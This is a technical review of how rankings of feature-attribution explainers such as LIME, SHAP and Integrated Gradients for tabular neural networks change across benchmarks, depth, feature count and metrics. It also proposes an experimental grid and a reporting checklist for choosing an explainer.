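Katakam's benchmark, *AGOP-IxG*, comes closest to isolating the effect of the function that generates the labels. Each dataset has 5,000 rows, 20 standardised features and three classes. Each network has four hidden layers of 256, 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units. Only the formulas that score the classes change between datasets. Each row's label is the class with the highest score after noise is added.

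- On the linear task, each class score is a weighted sum of the first five features.
- On the sparse task, the scores are sin(x₀) + x₁², x₂x₃ + x₄ and cos(x₀ + x₁) + x₃².
- On the interaction task, they are x₀x₁ + x₂, x₃x₄ + x₅ and x₀x₃ + x₁x₄.

The other 14 or 15 features have no effect on the labels. Katakam ran everything with four random seeds, using new data and a newly trained network for each. SHAP here means DeepExplainer, which doesn't sample subsets of features, with 200 background rows. The table gives each explainer's mean Spearman correlation with the known contributions and leaves out Katakam's own method.

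| Explainer | Linear | Sparse | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |

Between the linear and the interaction task, LIME moves from one end of the ranking to the other, while the other three explainers keep their order. The two rankings therefore agree on three pairs of explainers and disagree on three, so Kendall's tau is 0. It is also 0 between the linear and the sparse task. The interaction and sparse tasks, both nonlinear, give the same ranking, although Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input are practically tied on both.

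LIME's last place on the interaction task is more certain than its first place on the linear task. It leads SHAP by about 1.7 standard errors on the linear task but trails it by 0.236 on the interaction task, where no explainer's score varied by more than 0.010 between seeds. LIME's top-k overlap also falls, from 0.915 on the linear task to 0.367 on the interaction task. Random guessing would give 0.25 and 0.30, respectively.

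LIME's default bins would explain this. With them, a feature's score is roughly the difference between two averages over all the values of the other features. If x₁ averages zero, the product x₀x₁ also averages zero in every bin of x₀. LIME then gives both features a score near zero, even for a row where the product decides the class. The distance weights hardly help, because with 20 features and the default kernel, a perturbed copy of the row loses only about 4 per cent of its weight when one feature moves to a different bin. Katakam used default settings and didn't test whether a narrower kernel would restore LIME's ranking.

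### How far the scores can be trusted

Part of the fall in the scores comes from the metric. The known attribution is zero for every feature that a formula doesn't use, so those features tie, but an explainer usually gives them small, unequal values. On the linear task, where 15 features tie, such an explainer can score at most 0.76, even if it orders the other five perfectly. If the known attributions on the interaction task cover only the three or four features in the predicted class's formula, the limit there is between 0.62 and 0.70. That lower limit would account for part of SHAP's drop from 0.642 to 0.466, but LIME's drop is too large for it to explain.

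The networks may also have learned something other than the formulas. They reached 100 per cent accuracy on noisy training labels, so they must have memorised some of the noise. Test accuracy on the interaction task was about 84 per cent. Katakam attributes the gap to unavoidable label noise, but memorising can also make the learned function rougher than the formula. This could be why Gradient × Input ranks no higher than third on the two nonlinear tasks, even though the known attributions there are the formula's gradient times the input.

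Training also leaves the class scores partly undetermined, because a classifier's predictions depend only on the differences between them. A network can add the same function to all three scores without changing any prediction. The score for the first class may then depend on x₃ and x₄, and an explainer that correctly reports this would lose points. Katakam's results show that the task can change the ranking of explainers, but not how much of the change comes from the formulas and how much from how the networks fitted them.

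### Near-ties on real data

Katakam also ran remove-and-retrain (ROAR) on two real datasets, Adult Income (104 features after encoding) and Credit Card Default (23 features). The test removes up to half of the features, and the score is the area under the accuracy curve. Lower scores are better.

| Explainer | Adult Income | Credit Card Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
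| Gradient × Input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |

The two gradient-based explainers lead on the dataset with more features, and LIME and SHAP lead on the one with fewer. Tau between the two rankings is −0.33. This is weak evidence for an effect of feature count, although it fits the argument that perturbation methods struggle with many features, because the gaps between explainers are tiny. Dividing each area by the width of the curve gives an average accuracy, which differs between the best and worst of the four explainers by 0.7 percentage points on Adult Income and 1.8 on Credit Card Default. LIME's global ranking also came from only 500 training rows, while the other explainers used all of them.

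### Handcrafted and trained networks

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set network weights by hand so that each network computes a known formula exactly, which avoids the question of what it has learned. For comparison, they also trained ordinary networks on the same data, all with three hidden layers of 100 ReLU units. Every task has 10 features except the one with conflicting features, which has 20. Each result is an average over five trials.

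Each cell in the table gives the error on the handcrafted network, then the error on the trained one. Lower is better. The row for shattered gradients instead gives maximum sensitivity, a stability score, because that task has no known attribution. LIME here has no penalty.

| Test | LIME | KernelSHAP | Shapley Value Sampling | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.002 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.003 | 0.000 / 0.006 |
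| Conflicting features | 0.179 / 0.253 | 0.470 / 0.574 | 0.055 / 0.068 | 0.175 / 0.060 | 0.175 / 0.108 |
| Interacting features | 0.099 / 0.104 | 0.128 / 0.131 | 0.073 / 0.074 | 0.000 / 0.084 | 0.000 / 0.124 |
| Boolean AND | 0.064 / 0.072 | 0.355 / 0.187 | 0.010 / 0.045 | 0.000 / 0.044 | 0.094 / 0.066 |
| Boolean OR | 0.064 / 0.063 | 0.352 / 0.180 | 0.010 / 0.034 | 0.000 / 0.034 | 3.287 / 0.066 |
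| Meaningful zeros | 0.000 / 0.247 | 0.000 / 0.301 | 0.000 / 0.218 | 0.000 / 0.345 | 11.899 / 0.953 |
| Irrelevant features | 0.000 / 0.004 | 0.000 / 0.007 | 0.000 / 0.001 | 0.000 / 0.006 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Shattered gradients | 1.97 / 55.2 | 2.09 / 4.65 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 1.90 / 17.9 | 1.90 / 96.6 |

Every explainer passes the weighted-sum test. Gradient × Input fails on the handcrafted networks for Boolean OR and for meaningful zeros, where a zero carries information, such as a heart rate of 0. KernelSHAP fails on conflicting features and on both Boolean tests. LIME has moderate errors on those same three tests and on interacting features, and it is very unstable on the trained network for shattered gradients. Shapley Value Sampling does not fail any test outright.

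With depth held at three layers, the ranking of LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input on the trained networks changes with the task. The rank correlation (tau) between their order on the weighted sum and their order on the interacting features is 0, as it was between Katakam's linear and interaction tasks. The order on interacting features is uncertain because the errors vary by 0.07 to 0.11 between trials, more than the gap between first and last place.

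The number of samples that is enough for KernelSHAP on one function can be far too small on another. With ten features, its error is zero on the handcrafted weighted sum but 0.355 on Boolean AND. Shapley Value Sampling estimates the same Shapley values and has an error of 0.010 on AND, so most of KernelSHAP's error there must come from sampling. KernelSHAP's regression is exact for a weighted sum once the samples determine all the coefficients, but the output of AND depends on all ten inputs together.

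Other errors arise from the chosen definition of a correct attribution. Suppose a feature x has weight 1 if a category c is 0 and weight 3 if c is 1. For x = 2 and c = 1, the output is 6. Lee and colleagues define the correct attribution as (6, 0), giving x all the credit, while exact Shapley values with a zero baseline are (4, 2). Shapley methods therefore show an error even when they compute these values exactly.

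With conflicting features, a category c cancels the effect of a continuous feature x. If x would add 6, the benchmark defines the correct attribution as (6, −6). Shapley values are (3, −3), while the gradient methods give (0, 0) on the handcrafted network because the cancelling unit is off. The squared error of the Shapley values is then a quarter of the gradient methods' error, close to the reported ratio of 0.055 to 0.175. On the trained network, the error of Integrated Gradients falls to 0.060, about the same as that of Shapley Value Sampling. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation over several units, so fewer gradients are exactly zero.

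The two networks for shattered gradients also produce nearly the same outputs, with a mean squared error of 0.003. But similar outputs don't guarantee similar gradients, and the maximum sensitivity of Gradient × Input rises from 1.90 on one network to 96.6 on the other. Explainers that are close together on the first network are far apart on the second. However, each handcrafted network has its own architecture, so this comparison doesn't hold depth fixed.

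DeepLIFT, which the table omits, nearly matches Integrated Gradients on every test except irrelevant features. On that test, its error on the handcrafted network was 62.9, while every other explainer scored 0.000. Lee and colleagues traced this to the Captum library, which by default applies one of DeepLIFT's normalisation steps to the wrong output. Correcting the step reduced the error to zero and moved DeepLIFT from last to joint first.

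### The same features in another model

Earlier work had found that LIME's rank depends on the type of model. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used models that add up separate effects, each depending on one feature or a small group, so the true contribution of each effect is known. When features interact, they compare the interaction's contribution with the sum of the explainer's scores for those features, so the test doesn't penalise an explainer for how it splits the credit. None of their five explainers uses gradients.

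One comparison used two models trained on the Boston housing data with the same features and feature groups. One was a generalized additive model, which adds up smooth curves, and the other was a set of small neural networks whose outputs are added together. SHAP ranked first of the five explainers for both models, with a cosine distance of 0.001 from the true contributions (0 means the same direction). LIME was the worst for the additive model, at 0.709, but second best for the neural networks, at 0.182. One possible reason is that LIME multiplies a single slope by the feature's value, which works badly if the curve bends a lot, and the additive model's curves may have bent more than the networks' functions.

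The study also includes 2,000 synthetic models with 2 to 1,024 features. Errors grew with the number of features, the number of interactions and the number of features in each interaction. LIME produced explanations for only 39 per cent of the models, against 91 per cent for SHAP, and the large models it explained were the simpler ones. Because the functions changed along with the feature count, LIME appeared to improve as features were added, when its sampling problems should have made it worse.

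### Scaling, encoding and the question asked

Data preparation can change a ranking too. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) trained networks with three hidden layers on additive functions of 12 independent features, with 200 repetitions. For each feature, they measured the correlation between the explainer's scores and the feature's true effects across 1,000 test rows.

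Gradient × Input did about as well as Integrated Gradients and the Shapley-based methods when effects were linear and features were standardised, but it fell behind when effects were nonlinear. Methods with a zero baseline did worse when features were left unscaled or divided by their largest absolute value, and more so when effects were complicated. Using the training mean as the baseline reversed most of this decline for Integrated Gradients.

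Encoding categories differently changes the number of inputs without adding information. Twelve variables with 12 categories each become 144 columns if each category gets its own column, but only 12 if each category gets an arbitrary whole number. Methods with a zero baseline gave worse explanations with the 12 columns, probably because zero is not a neutral value on an arbitrary scale.

Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad did badly throughout this test because the true gradient of a linear function is the same for every row, so it cannot rise and fall with a feature's contribution. Koenen and Wright then ran a test with 20 features, only ten of which affected the output, and counted how many of those ten each explainer ranked in its top ten. On linear effects, Vanilla Gradients and SmoothGrad were now nearly perfect, while Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had clear weaknesses. An important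 feature contributes almost nothing in a row where its value is close to the baseline, but its derivative stays large. Both tests used the same kind of network. The two groups of explainers changed places because the first test measured how well they tracked a feature's contribution across rows, and the second measured how well they identified the features that mattered.

### Correlated features

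Some changes in the data leave the ranking of explainers unchanged. *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks* (Fluri, 2024) compares two synthetic settings with 20 features each. One keeps the correlations between features within ±0.3, and the other allows stronger ones. The network has three hidden layers with only 5, 4 and 2 sigmoid units, and each result is an average over 100 repetitions. "Determination" is the share of the variation in the true coefficients that an explainer's average scores account for.

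| Explainer | Determination, weak correlation | Determination, strong correlation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.236 | 0.174 |
| Shapley Value Sampling | 0.223 | 0.146 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.129 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.183 | 0.126 |
| LIME | 0.107 | 0.101 |

Four of the scores fell clearly and LIME's hardly moved, but the order stayed the same. The fall can't be due to a worse network, since the test R² rose from 0.50 to 0.61. Adding ten features that had no effect on the target, while keeping the correlations weak, also left the order unchanged. With five further irrelevant features, Shapley Value Sampling overtook DeepLIFT by 0.179 to 0.154, a gap of about 1.5 standard errors.

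The choice of metric mattered more. Infidelity measures how poorly an explainer's scores predict the change in output under small random noise, so lower is better. LIME was the best of the five explainers on this metric and DeepLIFT the worst, whether the correlations were weak or strong. Tau between the two metrics' rankings was −0.4 in both cases. Fluri's networks are tiny and fell well short of the achievable R² of about 0.86, so the stable order may not carry over to networks that fit their data well.

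### No explainer is best everywhere

Han and colleagues give a general reason to expect such reversals. The table shows where each of the eight explainers in their framework compares its linear model with the network, and what the linear model is fitted to match.

| Explainer | Where it compares | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise around the row | outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise around the row | gradients |
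| Vanilla Gradients | the same, with the noise shrinking to zero | gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | copies of the row scaled by 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient × Input | copies scaled by almost exactly 1 | gradients |
| LIME | features switched off, weighted by closeness | outputs |
| KernelSHAP | features switched off, with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | one feature switched off | change in output |

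The proof of their "no free lunch" theorem starts with any linear explanation and picks the input, anywhere in the input space, where the explanation is furthest from the network's output. Its error there must be at least as large as the worst error of the best possible linear model. If a neighbourhood is then defined as the straight line from the row to that input, the explanation does badly in this neighbourhood, even if it does well in its own.

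The sawtooth from the discussion of depth illustrates this. With one hidden layer, it rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Near x = 0.25, the explanation 2x is exact, but at x = 1 it gives 2 while the true output is 0, an error of 2. The best linear fit to the whole sawtooth is the constant ½, which is never off by more than ½. So over a neighbourhood that runs from 0.25 to 1, the local explanation has a larger maximum error than the constant.

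This result matters less in practice than its name suggests. The bad neighbourhood may include inputs that no user cares about. The theorem also gives a minimum error for one explanation without comparing it with another, so a stable ranking is still possible if one explainer beats a second in every neighbourhood that a benchmark tests. The theorem doesn't predict an effect of depth either. A sawtooth with three hidden layers has four teeth instead of one and gradients four times as large, but the best linear fit and the minimum error are both still ½.

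Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict life expectancy from 20 features, then changed the features that each explainer had ranked as least important. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best, even though the network and data were the same. The results were similar on other models and on the HELOC dataset.

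They recommend choosing an explainer that recovers a linear model exactly, then picking the neighbourhood that suits the purpose. Matching the neighbourhood to the purpose is useful, because finding the effect of a small change in income requires a different neighbourhood from finding what income contributed. But accuracy on linear models is a weak guide to choosing an explainer for nonlinear ones. In Katakam's benchmark, LIME came closest of the four to the known contributions on linear data and did worst on interactions.

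*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative if it lets a user rule out some of the functions that the model could have been. Common explainers are uninformative without assumptions about the function, but become informative once the user can assume that it is simple or robust. So if a network is rough enough, the user may learn little about it from even the top-ranked explainer.

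### Differences between datasets

Each dataset has its own labelling rule, so function shape is a confounder when a study compares feature counts across datasets. If LIME ranks first on a dataset with 7 features and last on one with 60, its sampling may have worked poorly with more features, or the larger dataset may contain more interactions. Katakam's results show that more interactions alone can produce the whole change.

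This objection doesn't apply to every finding. When Ortigossa and colleagues went from 4 features to 20, SHAP's attributions began to vary between runs on the same row. That change does point to sampling, because an exact calculation has no sampling error for any function, although a function's shape can make sampling errors larger. Differences in faithfulness don't show in the same way whether sampling caused them.

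Depth is different if the dataset stays the same, because it affects most explainers only through the learned function. Holding that function fixed would remove the effect of depth as well as the confounding. But if the deeper network was also trained on different data, the labelling rule has changed too, and its effect is mixed with that of the extra layers.

Function shape can also hide the effect of adding features. If the function for the 60-feature dataset happens to be nearly linear, LIME may gain as much from the simpler function as it loses from having more features to sample. The ranking would then stay the same even though the feature count had affected LIME.

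## How can a ranking be tested on a new model and dataset?

The most direct test is to train networks that differ only in depth and in the number of irrelevant features, run every explainer until its attributions stop changing, and compare the rankings. A change in ranking counts only if it is larger than the changes between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. Benchmarks of image networks have measured how well rankings carry over, but only some of their findings apply to an MLP on tabular data. Someone choosing an explainer can run a smaller test on their own model.

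### A grid of networks

Suppose all features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and five of them determine

g(x) = 2x₁ + x₂² + 2x₃x₄ − x₅.

The function g mixes linear effects, a curve and an interaction, because LIME went from first to last in Katakam's benchmark when the labelling rule changed from a linear one to one with interactions. Each row gets the label 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x))). A classifier that predicts these probabilities exactly has g as its raw score, so the correct attributions can be calculated from the formula. With a zero baseline, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both give (2x₁, x₂², x₃x₄, x₃x₄, −x₅), so using these as the correct attributions favours neither method. Explainers that measure sensitivity need to be ranked separately, against the correct sensitivities (2, 2x₂, 2x₄, 2x₃, −1).

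Crossing 1, 2, 4 and 8 hidden layers with 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 features gives 16 settings. The larger datasets keep the same rows, labels and relevant columns, and add columns of random noise. Training each setting with ten seeds produces 160 small networks. Adding layers of a fixed width also adds units, so one version of the experiment should use 64 units in every layer and another should divide 256 units among the layers.

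Two more sets of networks need no training. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so another ReLU layer with an identity weight matrix leaves them unchanged. Adding seven such layers to a network with one hidden layer produces a network with eight hidden layers that computes the same function. Every explainer should give both networks the same attributions, apart from sampling noise, and any other difference suggests a software fault.

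Similarly, adding 990 inputs with zero weights turns a 10-feature network into a 1,000-feature network that computes the same function. Gradients for the original features stay the same, so if KernelSHAP or LIME gets worse, the explainer's procedure must be the cause. Comparing this padded network with one trained on all 1,000 features then shows the effect of what the network learned.

The metric must also work at every feature count, and a rank correlation over all features does not. In this test, as in Katakam's benchmark, the irrelevant features are tied in true importance. An explainer that gives them small, unequal values can therefore score at most 0.94 with 10 features and 0.12 with 1,000, while one that gives them exact zeros can still score 1. Adding features could change the ranking of the explainers for this reason alone. It is better to count how many relevant features reach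 the top five, and to compute the rank correlation among those five only.

### Matching accuracy

If the eight-layer network with 1,000 features learns g badly, even a correct explanation of the network will score badly, and the effect of its lower accuracy will look like an effect of depth or feature count. Synthetic rows are easy to generate, so the simplest remedy is to use enough of them for the hardest setting to come close to the best possible accuracy, and to use the same number in every setting. Stopping the easier networks early would also match accuracy, but it would change their confidence. Some deep networks may still miss the target accuracy. The results should include how many do, because excluding them would leave only the deep networks that happened to train well.

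Fine-tuning can change one network's explanations much more than another's, even when the networks have similar accuracy. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, found this with three chest X-ray classifiers that all separated the classes almost perfectly after fine-tuning. They compared explanations only on the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning. That filter removes differences caused by corrected mistakes, but it also removes the hard cases, where people may most need an explanation.

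When the function g is known, a stricter check is to measure the average squared difference between g and the network's raw score on the test rows. If this difference is also similar across settings, a change in ranking is much harder to attribute to how well the networks learned. Results from unmatched networks are still worth reporting, because a deeper network in real use may well be more or less accurate than a shallow one.

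### Running the explainers fairly

An explainer can rank poorly because it used too few samples, which more computing time would fix. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, increased the number of samples until the scores and feature rankings stopped changing noticeably. They settled on 2,000 samples for two tabular datasets with 7 and 20 features, but only 100 for photographs, where LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions instead of pixels. This check therefore needs to be repeated for each new model and dataset. With 1,000 features, for example, 2,000 queries barely exceed the 1,998 that paired KernelSHAP needs for a unique solution.

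A practical way to choose the budget is to keep doubling it, running the explainer twice at each step with different seeds, until both runs agree on the top five features for, say, 95 per cent of rows. Two runs can agree and still be wrong, since LIME with a narrow kernel and a penalty may return scores near zero every time.

The padded networks make it possible to check KernelSHAP against exact Shapley values. Computing these values for 10 features takes only 1,024 subsets, and adding features that the network ignores doesn't change them. The exact answer for the padded 1,000-feature network is therefore the same ten scores followed by 990 zeros. For Integrated Gradients, the scores should add up to f(x) − f(x′). Sarpong and Commey also suggest comparing each explainer with a run of the same explainer that uses much more computation, and one of their worked examples checks 200 integration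 steps against 2,000.

The experiment should also rank the methods at equal computing time, to show what a user with limited time would get. Converged results show how well each method suits the network only when time is no obstacle, and default settings can hide large differences in computing time. In an image benchmark by Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), *Does Explainability Transfer?*, an explanation took 21 milliseconds with SmoothGrad, 480 with Integrated Gradients, 1,488 with LIME and 11,011 with Occlusion. Vanilla Gradients took 32 milliseconds, longer than SmoothGrad, although it needs only one gradient, so small differences in these timings mean little.

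All explainers should explain the raw score, because a probability also depends on the network's confidence. The contribution explainers should share one baseline. In this design the baseline is zero, which is also the mean of every feature. LIME needs at least two kernel widths, one fixed and one that grows with √d, and the report should state whether LIME sorted features into bins.

### Comparing the rankings

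The scores below are an invented example, with five networks per setting. Each score is the average share of the five relevant features that an explainer places in its top five.

| Explainer | 1 layer, 10 features | 8 layers, 10 features | 1 layer, 1,000 features | 8 layers, 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
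| SmoothGrad | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Between the first and last columns, KernelSHAP falls from first to third. Two of the six pairs switch order, so Kendall's tau is 0.33. But KernelSHAP's original lead over Integrated Gradients was only 0.02. Suppose its leads on the five networks were 0.05, −0.02, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.04. The 95 per cent interval for the average then runs from −0.02 to 0.06, and the two explainers should count as tied. If all the other gaps in those columns exceed the noise, four pairs keep their order, one is a tie, and only KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad switch, which raises tau to 0.5.

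That switch also reflects an interaction between depth and feature count. With 10 features, going from one layer to eight reduces KernelSHAP's lead over SmoothGrad by 0.01, from 0.12 to 0.11. With 1,000 features, the same change reduces it by 0.16, turning a lead of 0.06 into a deficit of 0.10. Neither depth nor feature count alone therefore describes the result well. The deeper network might have learned interactions among many features, which increase sampling error when the budget is small. If KernelSHAP recovers with a larger budget, sampling error was the cause.

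Comparing gaps leaves out any fall that all the explainers share, but gaps can also shrink artificially when scores approach 0 or 1.

Confidence intervals for tau need to account for variation between networks as well as between rows. Explanations of the same network are correlated, so 1,000 rows from each of five networks are not equivalent to 5,000 independent results. A bootstrap can account for this by drawing networks at random with replacement, then drawing rows within each one, and recomputing tau for each resample. The middle 95 per cent of those values gives the interval, though it will be rough with only five networks.

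Tau also needs a baseline. If the rankings from two networks with the same depth and features but different seeds typically have a tau of only 0.5, then a tau of 0.5 between the rankings from a one-layer network and an eight-layer network is no evidence that depth matters.

### How rankings carried over between image networks

Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 explainers on eight image classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs, in a benchmark dated August 2026. One classifier was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring pixels. The others were types of vision transformer, which divide a picture into patches and mix information between them. The average rank correlation between the networks' explainer rankings was only 0.35 (95 per cent interval 0.21 to 0.48). The correlation was 0.17 between the convolutional network and the transformer least like it.

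These correlations are for localisation, measured by whether the highest-scoring pixel falls in a box around the object. They also depend heavily on two methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, which build heat maps from a late layer of the network. Grad-CAM's localisation score fell from 0.98 to 0.55 between the two most different networks. Without those two methods, the published scores for the nine remaining explainers that run on every network give an average correlation of 0.60, and the correlation between the same two networks is 0.87.

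Those nine explainers' stability scores have a similar average correlation, 0.67. SmoothGrad and RISE, which scores pixels using random masks, are the two most stable on all eight networks. So the rankings of gradient and perturbation explainers, the kinds that also work on tabular data, carried over better than the headline figure suggests.

In their benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues could not reject the possibility that all the explainers performed equally well on faithfulness correlation (p = 0.57). Their method for deciding whether two explainers are tied can still help in planning a new test. With 11 explainers and eight networks, two average ranks had to differ by at least 5.34 places to count as different. With four explainers and five networks, the same formula requires a gap of 2.1 places out of a possible 3, and using 20 networks instead of five would halve that gap.

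An earlier and larger benchmark, LATEC, gave more encouraging results. In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), Klein, Lüth and colleagues tested 17 explainers with 20 metrics on photographs, three-dimensional scans and point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). They used three datasets and three networks for each type of input, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Within one type of input, rankings generally carried over between datasets and between networks. The main exceptions were the Grad-CAM family and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores back through the layers.

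Rankings changed much more between types of input. LIME's average faithfulness rank was 14.7 out of 17 on photographs, 8.8 out of 17 on scans and 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds. Klein and colleagues advise against LIME and KernelSHAP for high-dimensional inputs. But the group sizes they used imply that both methods scored about 196 patches per photograph, 64 blocks per scan and 1,024 separate points per point cloud, so LIME ranked best where it had the most features to score. The coarse patches may have hurt LIME's rank more than the number of inputs did, because many of the metrics change much smaller groups of pixels.

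For a tabular MLP, these benchmarks suggest extra checks on any explainer that depends on the network's internal layers, such as DeepLIFT. They can't show the effect of a fourth or eighth hidden layer, because the image networks also differ in how they combine information. Nishankar and colleagues' networks range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, and each result comes from a single random seed. The benchmarks also can't show the effect of adding columns to a table, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and form natural groups, unlike columns such as age and income.

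### Choosing an explainer for one model

The first step, as Krishna and colleagues recommend, is to decide what the explanation is for. Its purpose determines whether it should measure sensitivity or contribution. That choice determines which metric and baseline make sense, and usually leaves only a few candidate explainers.

The team should next test the explainers on its own data. Sarpong and Commey describe a procedure from text classification that adapts well to tables. The team adds a column that usually matches the label, retrains the network, and shuffles the column to confirm that predictions get worse. A good explainer should then rank the column near the top on rows where the network relies on it. The team can also add a few columns of random noise to check whether the explainer gives high ranks to columns the network doesn't rely on. The test should use the depth and encoding of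 the final model, and at least three to five training seeds. It covers only the added columns, so an explainer could pass and still mishandle interactions among the real features.

Most practitioners have no procedure for testing a ranking. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several explainers on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In a second study, the researchers showed 25 participants pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants disagreed with one explanation and picked another, they often cited the method's theory or publication date, or said that the result matched their intuition. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7 per cent of the conflicts in which it appeared, and Gradient × Input in only 7 per cent. Intuition is an unreliable test, because an explanation that looks wrong may accurately reflect a fault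 in the model.

Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, half relied on personal rules of thumb and about a third had no clear way to resolve them. Sarpong and Commey propose checking possible causes in order:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and treat the same columns as features.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in missing features.
3. Measure each method's sampling or integration error against a run with a larger budget.
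4. Treat the disagreement as real only if it survives the first three checks.

The third check matters most when the dataset has many features. Krishna and colleagues found that overall disagreement among explanation methods did not change drastically between datasets with 7 and 128 features, but LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods at 128 features. Sampling error could explain the lower agreement.

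Some disagreements will remain however large the budget, such as the one between Integrated Gradients and Shapley values over min(x₁, x₂). Averaging the two attributions would hide the interaction between features that causes the disagreement. Setting each feature to the baseline separately, and then both at once, shows this interaction directly with three extra queries.

Whichever explainer a team chooses, others need its settings to interpret the results. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist as a proposal, not an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies the items to a tabular MLP.

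| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Layers, width, training data; raw score or probability |
| Features | Whether a category's columns count as one feature; signed or absolute scores |
| Baseline | Zero, training mean, or the number of background rows |
| Missing features or perturbations | Independent or conditional replacement; LIME's bins and kernel width |
| Path or sampling | Integration steps, or how the explainer draws subsets |
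| Guarantees | For example, whether scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) |
| Approximation | Budget, seeds and variation between runs |
| Sanity check | Whether attributions change when weights or labels are randomised |
| Evidence | At least one faithfulness and one stability metric |
| Known weaknesses | For example, correlated features |

The checklist includes the explainer's seeds but not repeated training of the model. A report of a ranking should also include the number of trained networks and the variation between them.

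### The case for a default explainer

Few teams can test every explainer on every new model, and a fixed default makes explanations comparable over time and between teams. It also stops people from trying several methods and keeping the most convenient answer, a serious risk when so many choose an explainer by intuition. Klein and colleagues suggest Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, as a first choice. It ranked well for both faithfulness and stability on photographs and scans, but only about average on point clouds, and their benchmark has no tabular data.

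Elangovan and Ting argue that one well-chosen method is not enough, because there is no agreed way to match methods to networks and a network can look stable under one method and much less so under another. This is a strong objection to calling a model's explanations stable in general. It is a weaker objection to using one method and limiting claims to that method, which Elangovan and Ting accept.

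For an MLP, a sensible default explainer is one whose errors the team can detect. Integrated Gradients meets this standard for questions about contributions, because it uses no random samples and its scores should add up to a known total, the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. With about ten features, exact Shapley values are also practical to compute. A team should fix the baseline in advance, rerun the planted-column test whenever the architecture or encoding changes, and switch only if another explainer outperforms the default by more than results vary between retrained networks.
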